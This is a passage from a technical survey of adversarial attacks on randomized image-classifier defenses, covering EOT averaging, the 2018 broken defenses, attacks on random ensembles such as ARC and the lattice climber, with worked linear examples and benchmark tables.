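For a mean of length 1 and a total variance of 99, and a margin of 1 on a linear classifier, the results are:

| Draws per gradient | Cosine with the mean gradient | Perturbation length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

This describes a single step. An attack with many steps sees new draws each time, so some of the noise cancels along the way.

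An attacker who doesn't know μ can check the alignment by computing two separate averages of m draws at the same picture and taking the cosine between them. This cosine should be about ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V/m), the square of the figure in the table, so if it is 0.5, each average has a cosine of about 0.71 with μ. Raff and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.016 between attack steps against their barrage of transformations, with 40 draws per step. If sampling noise alone caused this, V would be about 2,500 times ‖μ‖², and an alignment of 0.71 would take about 2,500 draws. The estimate is rough because the picture also changed between steps.

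Däubener and Fischer also argue that more attack draws can never fully cancel the benefit of randomness, because the defender's draws stay random and the angle stays above zero. The angle alone overstates this benefit. In the example above, the defender's single-draw gradient has a length of about 10, and its cosine with even a perfect estimate of μ is only 0.1. The outcome depends on the product of the two, which is 1, the same as for the averaged classifier. The paper's own calculation shows that the expected value of this product does not depend on how many draws the defender uses. In the linear case, then, only chance variation in the margin and gradient protects an individual draw from an attacker with a perfect estimate of μ.

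The experiments used small networks on FashionMNIST and two larger CIFAR-10 networks that keep dropout on during prediction. In most tests, the attacker took a single gradient step with an ℓ2 budget, using 1 to 100 draws and sometimes 1,000, and each prediction was averaged over 100 draws. Accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws, though for some networks it fell very little after five. More draws also lowered accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, even though the one-draw attack then uses 100 different networks.

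On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they tested an adversarially trained network with random weights in its last layer:

| Attack draws | Accuracy under attack | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 0.255 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.268 |

These cosines roughly fit the approximation if V is about 0.9 times ‖μ‖². More draws could then raise the cosine only to about 0.28, and ten draws already bring it close to that limit.

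Changing the number of draws the defender used had much less effect. As it rose from 1 to 100, accuracy under attack went from 42.6% to 42.8% for the network with a dropout rate of 0.3, and from 47.2% to 47.0% for the one with a rate of 0.6. The largest change, on a FashionMNIST network, was from 44.7% to 48.0%.

The network with more dropout was also the more robust of the two, which the authors attribute to its higher variance. In the published table, however, the gradient standard deviation of both networks rounds to 0.0000, while the average gradient is 16% shorter in the network with more dropout. This shorter gradient could also explain the result, since a shorter gradient makes any network harder to attack, random or not.

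### The defences that failed in 2018

Athalye and colleagues used EOT in a study of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they deprived the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The team defeated six of the seven completely and one in part, while keeping to the defenders' budgets and access rules. Three of the six used randomness.

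To attack the activation pruning of Dhillon and colleagues, the attackers averaged ten gradients per step and ran many steps, whereas the original tests had mostly used one step. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divides by probabilities close to zero, which made some gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The bias from image-dependent pruning evidently did not stop the attack.

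The random resizing defence of Xie and colleagues kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, which used preset patterns. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at each step of the attack. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label, their attack produced the target label every time and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

An attack on this defence counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws, and accuracy still fell to 0%. A perturbation that fools the classifier on 90% of draws passes that test only about 35% of the time, so the result implies error probabilities very close to 1. Activation pruning did slightly better by the same standard, with accuracy below 10%.

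The third defence was a set of input transformations by Guo, Rana and colleagues, some random and some fixed. It included random cropping and a method that rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. The designers reported over 60% accuracy for the best versions and considered it particularly crucial that the attacker did not know the random choices. EOT alone was enough to defeat cropping. The patch method is random and non-differentiable, so the attackers combined EOT with BPDA. They reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget the designers considered.

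Researchers kept proposing random defences after these results. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke more of them in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, including one that blends each input with other images before classifying it. They concluded that adding randomness to a defence rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it.

### Random transformations and poor gradients

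Raff and colleagues' barrage of transformations survived longer. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they tested it with EOT and BPDA together. Many of the transformations have no usable gradient, so the quality of the test depended on BPDA.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA attack was ineffective and had probably made the barrage look more robust than it was. To avoid beating only a badly tuned version, they tried to build the strongest defence of this kind. They selected the transformations deliberately and set their parameters by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier trials to pick the next one. The defence still was not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then used their new attack for adversarial training, which raised robustness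 substantially.

Adding draws works when EOT fails because of noise, but when BPDA supplies a poor gradient, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. The check with two independent averages would not reveal this problem, since both share the same bias.

### When averaging is unnecessary

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether the published attacks needed EOT. They reran five of them using the original code, but with one draw per step and an adjusted number and size of steps.

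| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Plain PGD broke random resizing with 200 gradient computations, whereas the original attack had used 30,000. Gao and colleagues attribute this to PGD already averaging over draws from step to step. Their explanation agrees with the bound that depends on mT, though that bound does not cover signed steps. EOT still had a small advantage in three of the five cases. Against the statistical detector, it did better than PGD with the same number of gradient computations.

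They then tested when EOT becomes worthwhile by attacking ImageNet networks that add Gaussian noise to the input. The attacker had a target label and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the defender took a majority vote over 500 draws. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, plain PGD performed well if it ran long enough. At 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one draw per step, which also takes 1,000 gradient computations.

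They recommend starting with a well-tuned standard attack before building anything more complicated, because that shows how weak an attacker can be and still succeed. They do not suggest dropping EOT from evaluations. When plain PGD fails against a very noisy defence, the attack may need more draws per step. Averaging can also fail on small random ensembles, where the gradients of different members can cancel.

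### Robustness against invariance

A defender who adds more noise to a weakly randomised defence usually retrains the network on randomised examples, because a network that has never seen the noise makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Retraining makes the network more invariant, meaning that its answer changes less from draw to draw. Gao and colleagues argue that this invariance removes the protection. If a network gave the same label under every draw, an attacker could ignore the randomness.

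They prove a version of this for a problem with one input number x and two equally common classes. In one class x is normally distributed around +1, and in the other around −1, both with variance 1. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ² to x, which spreads the inputs out and shifts them upward. The defender can then refit the threshold to correct for the shift and take a vote over many draws, which recovers the original classifier.

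Their measure of robustness is the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack. With σ = 1 and a budget of 0.5, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old threshold | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, refitted threshold | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
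| Noise, refitted threshold, vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The surviving share falls as the defender restores invariance, consistent with the theorem. The middle columns show that adding noise never raises accuracy under attack above the undefended 69.1%. Noise raises the surviving share because it makes the classifier misclassify many vulnerable images before the attack begins. An evaluation that discards initially misclassified images can therefore make a harmful defence look useful.

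The proof covers only this one-dimensional setting, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental. On Imagenette, Gao and colleagues attacked networks whose inputs passed through up to six of the barrage's transformations, before and after training the networks on transformed images. Training raised accuracy on unattacked images above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Gaussian noise gave a similar pattern. At standard deviations of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never worked on networks trained without noise, but they worked much more often after training with it.

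They did not run this comparison on the full barrage because it would have required too much training. The result does not affect certificates from randomised smoothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a better random defence would split a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands in speech. The network could then answer well from any one part, and a perturbation aimed at one part would not carry over to the others.

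## Random ensembles attacked one member at a time

An attacker can compute the exact average gradient of a random ensemble of two or three members without sampling, by weighting each member's gradient by that member's probability. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) used this approach to test a classifier that picks one of two networks at random for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept 55% accuracy under PGD on the exact average loss, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

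Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this attack can miss perturbations that a simpler one finds, because a higher average loss does not always mean a higher error probability. They abbreviate the attack as APGD, but an unrelated attack has the same abbreviation, so "averaged-loss PGD" is clearer.

### An example where the average misleads

Take a picture with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both zero, whose true label is +1. The ensemble has two linear members, each with probability one half:

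f₁ = x₁ + 0.8  and  f₂ = x₂ + 0.8

A member outputs +1 when its score is positive and −1 otherwise. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. Lowering x₁ by more than 0.8 makes f₁ misclassify the input, and lowering x₂ by more than 0.8 does the same to f₂. Causing both errors would take a perturbation longer than 1.13, which exceeds the budget, so the highest possible error is 0.5.

Averaged-loss PGD raises the average of the two logistic losses, log(1 + e⁻ᶠ). At the starting point, the gradients for f₁ and f₂ have equal length, with the first pointing left and the second pointing down. Their average points diagonally down and left, and the attack follows it to the edge of the budget at (−0.707, −0.707). Both scores are still positive there, at 0.09.

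| Picture | f₁ | f₂ | Average loss | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| (−0.707, −0.707) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

The diagonal point has the highest average loss within the budget, so a better optimiser would not help. A different starting point would not help either. If the attack started at (−1, 0), which already fools f₁, small gradient steps would move it down along the edge towards the diagonal, and f₁ would become correct again.

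Averaging fails in this example for every budget between 0.8 and 1.13, and it can do much worse with more members. Suppose there are 26 equally likely members, each using a different number in the picture, with fᵢ = xᵢ + 0.2. With a budget of 1, the averaged attack lowers every number by 0.196 and fools none of them. Using the same budget on only 24 of the numbers would lower each by 0.204 and cause an error of 92%. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* had already noted in 2019 that attacking the average of several classifiers could be arbitrarily ineffective.

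### The auxiliary classifier

Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the failure with a theorem about linear members and two labels. Give member i the score fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and the probability qᵢ, and let λᵢ be the probability that this member currently assigns to the wrong label. The gradient of its loss is −y·λᵢ·wᵢ, so the gradient of the average loss is

−y · Σ qᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

PGD would also take this direction against a single linear classifier with weights Σ qᵢ λᵢ wᵢ, which the paper calls the auxiliary classifier. By the theorem, averaged-loss PGD makes exactly the same move at every step as ordinary PGD would make against this classifier. The proof is by induction. Both attacks start at the same point, and normalising the step removes the effect of the gradient's size, so if they agree after one step, they agree after the next. The λᵢ change as the attack changes the image, so each step can have a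 different auxiliary classifier.

In the example, both λ start at 0.31 and the auxiliary weights are (0.155, 0.155). A classifier with those weights is most vulnerable along the diagonal, but it isn't in the ensemble. The same problem arises if the attacker averages the members' scores instead of their losses. The average score is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.8, which also falls fastest along the diagonal.

Averaging can still work, despite the theorem, when the members' weight vectors point in similar directions. The auxiliary classifier's weight vector then points in a similar direction too, so a perturbation that fools this classifier tends to fool every member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe such members as having aligned vulnerabilities.

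### The inconsistency proof

Consistency has to hold for every ensemble whose members all label the clean input correctly, so Dbouk and Shanbhag needed only one such ensemble on which averaged-loss PGD misses an available perturbation to prove it inconsistent. They chose two members with opposite weights and the same positive bias. In the simplest version, the members are f₁ = x + 1 and f₂ = −x + 1, the clean input is x = 0 with true label +1, and the budget is 2. The two members' gradients cancel at x = 0, so the attack never moves. Moving to x = 2 would have given f₂ a score of −1 and the ensemble an error of 0.5.

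This proof assumes that the attack starts exactly where the gradients cancel, but PGD often starts from a random point. From any other start in this example, the average loss rises away from the centre, so the attack reaches a point that fools one member. In the earlier example with f₁ = x₁ + 0.8 and f₂ = x₂ + 0.8, small steps from any start lead to the same point, which fools neither member. Dbouk and Shanbhag include a diagram of this kind of failure but do not use it in the proof. A proof based on the earlier example would also cover random starts.

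### How ARC works

Their alternative is ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It considers one member at a time and checks the ensemble's actual accuracy after each move. For linear members and two labels, it goes through the ensemble once:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero and sort the members from most to least probable.
2. For the next member, compute the distance ζ from the clean picture to the member's decision boundary, and the direction g of the shortest route there. Under the ℓ2 norm, ζ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖ and g = −y·w / ‖w‖. Under ℓ∞, g = −y·sign(w), and the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖ in the formula for ζ.
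3. Choose a step size β. If d is the distance from the current altered picture, x + δ, to the same boundary, then β = ε·d / (ε − ζ) + ρ, where ρ is a small positive number (0.05ε in the authors' code).
4. Add βg to δ and rescale the result to length ε. This gives the candidate perturbation.
5. Run the candidate through all the members. Keep it if the ensemble's expected accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise go back to the old δ.

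The step-size formula does not apply to the first member, where any positive step gives the candidate εg after rescaling. It also does not apply when ζ is at least ε, since the member is then out of reach.

In the example, suppose ARC takes f₁ first. The shortest route to its boundary is to the left, so the candidate is (−1, 0). This fools f₁ and halves the accuracy, so ARC keeps it. For f₂, both ζ and d are 0.8, which gives

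β = 1 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) + 0.05 = 4.05

Moving 4.05 units down from (−1, 0) gives (−1, −4.05), and rescaling to length 1 gives (−0.24, −0.97). This candidate fools f₂, but f₁ is correct again. The accuracy is still 0.5, and ARC accepts ties, so it finishes with an error of 0.5, the highest possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say that ARC accepts a candidate only if it is a strict improvement. Under that rule, ARC would have kept (−1, 0), with the same error.

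### Why ARC is consistent on linear members

Suppose every member labels the clean image correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools member m. Then m's decision boundary is less than ε from the image, so ζ < ε. ARC's acceptance rule never lets accuracy rise, so if ARC has fooled any member before it reaches m, the final error will be above zero.

If it has not, the current δ fools nobody and has length 0 or ε. With length 0, the candidate is εg, which moves the picture a distance ε straight towards a boundary that is only ζ away. With length ε, the old δ may have moved the picture away from m's boundary, by a distance s = d − ζ. The new candidate then moves it towards the boundary by

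ε(β − s) / ‖δ + βg‖

By the triangle inequality, the length in the denominator is at most ε + β. The candidate is therefore certain to cross the boundary if ε(β − s) / (ε + β) is greater than ζ, which rearranges to

β > ε·d / (ε − ζ)

ARC's step is this bound plus ρ, so the candidate fools m and the accuracy falls below 1.

The proof is even shorter under the strict acceptance rule. The perturbation stays at zero until ARC fools a member, so every candidate up to that point is εg. The special step size therefore affects only how many more members ARC fools after the first.

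The proof does not account for the range of valid pixel values. If the attacker has to clip the candidate to that range, the clipped candidate may not cross the decision boundary.

The condition on the clean picture is also necessary. For example, suppose f₁ = x₁ − 0.1 and f₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.8, again with equal probabilities, a true label of +1, a starting point at zero and an ℓ2 budget of 1. f₁ is already wrong, so the error starts at 0.5. The perturbation (0.05, −0.99) would make both members wrong. But the shortest route across f₂'s boundary also increases x₁, which corrects f₁, and ARC finishes with an error of 0.5 whichever member it attacks first. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe ARC as effective on linear members, but effectiveness also covers pictures like this one, so the example is an exception to their claim.

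### Where one pass falls short

An attack has to fool only one member to be consistent, and ARC can stop well below the highest possible error. If the budget in the first example rises to 1.2, averaged-loss PGD reaches (−0.85, −0.85) and fools both members, whereas ARC fools only f₂. ARC first moves to (−1.2, 0), then takes a step of 2.46 towards f₂'s boundary and ends at (−0.53, −1.08).

The cause is that the second step is too large. The formula for β gives a step large enough to fool the member even in the worst case the triangle inequality allows, which is more than necessary when the directions are perpendicular. Here any step above about 1.07 would fool the member, and one just above it would have fooled both members. β is therefore not always the smallest step that fools the member, although Dbouk and Shanbhag describe it that way in a talk on the paper.

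One pass of ARC fools ten members of the 26-member ensemble. Each new step shrinks the earlier changes when ARC rescales, so members it fooled early become correct again. The resulting 38% error is far above the 0% from averaged-loss PGD but far below the achievable 92%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared ARC and averaging on pairs of linear classifiers, varying the angle between the two weight vectors from 0 to 180 degrees. Each attack beat the other over part of that range. ARC tends to do better when the two classifiers are vulnerable to perturbations in different directions, and averaging tends to do better when one direction works against both.

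### From linear members to deep networks

A deep network has curved decision boundaries and usually more than two labels, so ARC replaces it with a linear approximation around the current altered picture. If the network classifies that picture as a penguin, ARC computes the penguin score's lead over each other label's score and the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixels. It divides each lead by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary with that label. ARC then uses the distance and direction of the nearest boundary as ζ and g.

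The approximation is reliable only near the picture, so the attack works in rounds. In each round it builds a small perturbation of length η by visiting every member in turn and computing a new approximation for each. It adds this perturbation to the one from earlier rounds, projects the sum back inside the budget and applies the acceptance rule. If a member already misclassifies the picture, crossing its nearest boundary may restore the correct label. The acceptance rule blocks such a step if it would raise the accuracy.

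Computing a gradient for every label is slow when there are many labels. For CIFAR-100, Dbouk and Shanbhag restricted the search to the four highest-scoring labels after the current one. This cut the time to attack 10,000 images from about 50 minutes to under four. Measured accuracy rose by 0.04 percentage points under ℓ2 and 0.13 under ℓ∞, so the shortcut weakens the attack very slightly.

Most of the consistency proof does not carry over to deep ensembles. The distances and directions are now estimates, so a step that should cross a boundary may fall short of it, and the projection can undo part of a step. The acceptance rule still works because it uses the real networks, not their approximations. Any error that ARC finds is therefore real, but a failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

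### Tests on the defence of Pinot and colleagues

Boosted adversarial training, the method of Pinot and colleagues, trains one network on adversarial examples, then a second on adversarial examples made against the first, so that an attack on the first should fail on the second. In the published tests, the defender used the second network for 20% of predictions. Under averaged-loss PGD, the ensemble gained about 14 percentage points over a single adversarially trained network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Pinot and colleagues cautioned that the ensemble had no certificate and that better attacks tend to appear.

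Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt these ensembles on four datasets and chose the probabilities that gave the best accuracy under averaged-loss PGD, which were about 0.9 for the first network. They used ResNet-18 for ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-20 for the others, and ran each attack for 20 steps, or 50 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget was 128/255 and the ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The single network is the first member used alone.

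| Dataset and norm | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Ensemble, averaged-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ2 | 68.35 | 65.50 | 74.66 | 60.15 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 62.43 | 61.13 | 69.21 | 55.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 34.60 | 31.88 | 41.91 | 28.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
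| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 47.61 | 45.96 | 49.62 | 42.09 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the ensemble appears to gain more than 15 points over the single network when the attacker averages the losses. Under ARC, its accuracy drops from 61.10% to 40.71%, below the single network's 45.66%. Four other network designs gave the same ordering on CIFAR-10 under both norms.

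Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the ensembles are less robust than a single adversarially trained network, but their main comparison attacks the ensemble with ARC and the single network with the slightly weaker PGD. When ARC is used on both, the ensemble's deficit on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.7. On SVHN under ℓ∞, the ensemble moves from behind to 3 points ahead. It is still behind in the other seven rows.

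The second network helps the attacker because its accuracy is 0% under attacks aimed at it, in every row of the table. When no attack on a picture fools the first network, the attacker can fool the second and succeed whenever the defender draws it. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing each network in ResNet-20 ensembles and found that accuracy under ARC was highest when the defender always used the first network.

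They also tried an ordinary PGD attack on the first network alone. When the defender chose that network at least 80% of the time, this attack was stronger than every averaged attack they tested, but weaker than ARC. Anyone testing an ensemble with one dominant member can run the same check with standard code.

The ℓ∞ setup favours ARC because its step size was the whole budget, which worked best for it, while averaged-loss PGD used a conventional step of a quarter of the budget. A better step size for PGD might have narrowed the gap somewhat. Under ℓ2, where both attacks had the same settings, ARC still reduced accuracy by 4 to 15 points more than PGD did.

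### More restarts and other ensembles

An attack that fails can sometimes succeed from a different starting point, so Dbouk and Shanbhag gave averaged-loss PGD a random start and then ten random restarts. Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ensembles went up slightly:

| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged-loss PGD | 69.21% | 61.10% |
| With a random start | 69.28% | 62.80% |
| With ten random restarts | 70.14% | 62.95% |
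| ARC | 55.44% | 40.71% |

More restarts made the attack weaker because the attack keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss. In the two-member example, that rule would choose the harmless diagonal point over (−1, 0). An evaluator can avoid this by keeping the perturbation with the highest error probability, which is easy to compute exactly for a small ensemble. Extra restarts then cannot raise the measured accuracy, although they may all still fail to find an adversarial example.

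Attacking the averaged loss also did badly against networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives networks different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three ResNet-20 networks released by DVERGE's designers, choosing among them with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made against the others but had no resistance to attacks aimed at itself. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under averaged-loss PGD, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, and 14.88% under ARC. This means that, on average, more than 2.5 of the three networks mislabel each image altered by ARC. The networks' weaknesses therefore overlapped a good deal, even though an attack on one network rarely transferred to another.

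ARC also beat averaged-loss PGD on ensembles trained with two other diversity methods, ADP and TRS. The margin was wide for TRS, which promotes dissimilar gradients among the members. These gradients partly cancel when averaged, so such training can raise the accuracy measured by averaged-loss PGD without making the ensemble harder to fool.

The gap between the two attacks was much smaller on ensembles of up to eight networks, each given ordinary adversarial training from a different random start, with ARC only slightly stronger. Accuracy under both attacks rose with the number of networks, but by less than three points even with eight. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend this simple construction as a baseline for future ensemble defences.

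These results date from 2022, and stronger attacks have followed. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduced ARC-R, which visits the members in random order. This works better when the members are equally likely, because sorting by probability then gives no useful order and a fixed order favours some members. The lattice climber attack of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) aims to fool as many members as possible at once. It finds perturbations that both ARC and PGD-based attacks miss, according to *Research activities in Integrity* (Audigier, Bas and colleagues, 2026), a project report co-written by one of the attack's designers.

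## Fooling as many members of a random ensemble as possible

With an ℓ2 budget of 1.2 against the pair f₁ = x₁ + 0.8 and f₂ = x₂ + 0.8, averaged-loss PGD fools both members at (−0.849, −0.849), while ARC fools only one, whether or not it accepts ties.

The points that fool both members fill a small curved triangle at the edge of the region the attacker can reach, covering about a thousandth of that region's area. With a budget of 1, ARC still fools one member, but averaged-loss PGD fools neither. An attack that works at both budgets has to identify which members it can fool together.

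### Why the best set is hard to find

An ensemble of m members has 2ᵐ subsets, and the attacker wants the most probable one that a single perturbation can fool.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* proves that a related problem, finding a perturbation that makes the error exactly equal to a given number B, is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to exactly B. Each number in the list becomes the probability of one linear member. Each member depends on a different pixel value, so the attacker can fool any subset of them, and reaching an error of exactly B means solving Subset Sum.

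However, in these ensembles the attacker can fool every member at once, which gives the highest possible error without any search. The theorem therefore shows that reaching an exact error is hard, but it does not show that maximising the error is hard.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the stronger result that, when all members are linear and equally likely, it is NP-hard to decide whether some perturbation causes an error of at least β. Their proof starts from a problem that Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann studied in 1995, which is to find values that satisfy at least a given fraction of a list of linear inequalities. Each inequality becomes a member, which a perturbation fools by satisfying the inequality. The perturbation budget is large enough to reach every region between the members' decision boundaries, so a fast algorithm for finding the best attack would also solve the inequality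 problem.

The proof uses a large budget, but dividing every member's bias by 100 shrinks the whole arrangement a hundredfold, so the same hard problem fits into a hundredth of that budget. The proof still needs both the number of members and the number of pixels to grow. It also concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular ensemble of five or eight members is hard to attack.

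Perdomo and Singer give an exact method for a small, fixed number of linear members. With n members and k labels there are kⁿ combinations of answers, and the pictures that produce a given combination form a convex set. The attacker finds the shortest perturbation into each set by solving a quadratic program, discards those longer than ε and keeps the one that causes the highest error. For f₁ and f₂ there are four sets, at distances 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.13. With ε = 1.2, the attacker can reach all of them, including the one where both members are wrong.

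Five members with three labels require 243 such programs, and twenty members with two labels require over a million. For a fixed number of members, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of pixels. The method does not work for deep networks, whose regions are not convex.

### The reverse hinge loss

A faster approach is to choose a set of members and test whether one perturbation can fool them all. For a linear member with score f and a true label y of +1 or −1, the reverse hinge loss is

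max( y·f(x′), 0 )

It is positive while the member is correct and zero once the member is wrong. For a set S, the attacker minimises the average

R(S, x′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( y·fᵢ(x′), 0 ), summed over the members of S

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this the sum of reverse hinge losses. Each y·fᵢ is a linear function of the picture, the larger of a linear function and zero is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Every local minimum of R is therefore a global minimum. R is zero exactly where every member of S is wrong, if a score of zero counts as an error. A member that is already wrong adds nothing to the gradient unless a later step makes it correct again.

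Perdomo and Singer apply the standard theorem for PGD on convex functions. If every weight vector has length 1 and PGD takes T steps of size ε/√T from the clean picture, the average of the resulting pictures has a loss within ε/√T of the minimum. With a budget of ε = 1.2, guaranteeing a loss within 0.01 of the minimum takes 14,400 steps. If one perturbation can fool all of S, the minimum is zero, so the final loss is close to zero.

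If no perturbation can fool all of S, the perturbation that minimises R may be a poor attack. With a budget of 1, R for the pair f₁ and f₂ is lowest at (−0.707, −0.707), where it equals 0.09, but this perturbation fools neither member. At (−1, 0), which fools f₁, R is 0.4. R is therefore a good test of whether one perturbation can fool every member of a set, but it compares perturbations poorly when none can.

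### How the lattice climber works

The lattice climber attack uses R only as a test. It builds up a pool of members that it can fool together, moving up the ordering of sets one member at a time. For linear members and two labels, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty pool and the perturbation δ = 0.
2. Add the next member to the pool, usually going from the most probable to the least.
3. Starting from x + δ, run T steps of PGD with step size η to minimise R for the pool.
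4. If R reaches zero, the new perturbation fools the whole pool, so keep it as δ.
5. Otherwise, remove the new member and return to the old δ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining members, then return x + δ.

With a budget of 1.2 and a step size of 0.3, the attack on f₁ and f₂ starts with only f₁ in the pool. Each step lowers x₁ by 0.3, so after three steps the picture is at (−0.9, 0) and f₁ is wrong. The attack then adds f₂. Only f₂ now contributes to the gradient, and R divides its loss by two, so each step lowers x₂ by 0.15. Five steps reach (−0.9, −0.75). The sixth would reach (−0.9, −0.9), which is outside the budget, so the projection brings the picture back to (−0.849, −0.849). Both scores are now −0.049, so both members are wrong.

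With a budget of 1, the first three steps are the same, but PGD cannot bring R to zero for both members. The attack drops f₂ and returns (−0.9, 0), which causes the highest error possible within that budget.

| Attack | Error with budget 1 | Error with budget 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged-loss PGD | 0 | 1 |
| ARC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lattice climber | 0.5 | 1 |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the climber as intermediate between the other two attacks, because it starts with one member's gradient, as ARC does, and combines more gradients as the pool grows.

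### Why the final set is maximal

The proof assumes that PGD in step 3 always finds a perturbation that fools the pool if one exists. Suppose the attack ends with the pool S, but some perturbation fools both S and a rejected member h. The attack never removes a member it has accepted, so when it tested h, the pool contained only members of S. The same perturbation would have fooled that pool and h together, so PGD would have succeeded and h would have joined the pool. This contradicts the rejection of h, so no other member can be added to S, and the set is maximal.

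The proof in the 2025 paper has a small inconsistency. It relies on the region for a larger set lying inside the region for a smaller one. This is true of the plain overlaps in the 2023 preprint, but not of the regions defined in the 2025 paper. The inconsistency does not affect the conclusion, because the maximal sets are the same under both definitions.

### What a finite number of steps can achieve

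The assumption about PGD is a bigger problem, because R changes continuously and can take any small positive value. In the extended version of their paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues argue that R can take only finitely many values, the smallest positive one being 1/m. This is true of the share of members that are still correct. If it were true of R, any loss below 1/m would be zero, and slightly more than ε²m² steps of size ε/√T would be enough to reach it.

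The argument fails for two members that depend on a single number x, f₁ = x + 0.5 and f₂ = −x − 0.6, with a true label of +1 and a budget of 1. Both members are wrong when x is between −0.6 and −0.5. The formula requires more than four steps, so suppose the attack takes five, each of size 0.447. With two members in the pool, each step moves x by half of that. Starting from 0, x goes to −0.22, −0.45 and −0.67, skipping the interval where both are wrong. Now f₂ is correct, so the next step returns x to −0.45, and x then moves back and forth without ever landing in the interval. Smaller steps would solve this case, but for any step size and number of steps fixed in advance, a narrow enough interval in the wrong place causes the same failure.

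The theorem can be repaired when the region that fools the whole pool has an interior. Some picture z within the budget then fools every member of the pool by a margin γ, meaning that y·fᵢ(z) ≤ −γ for each of them. Let v be the current picture, g the gradient of R there, and a the share of the pool that is still correct. Each of those members has a positive y·fᵢ at v and a value of at most −γ at z, so

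g · (v − z) ≥ aγ

With weight vectors of length 1, the length of g is at most a. For a pool of m members and a step size η no larger than γ, the next picture v′ satisfies

‖v′ − z‖² ≤ ‖v − z‖² − 2ηaγ + η²a² ≤ ‖v − z‖² − ηγ/m

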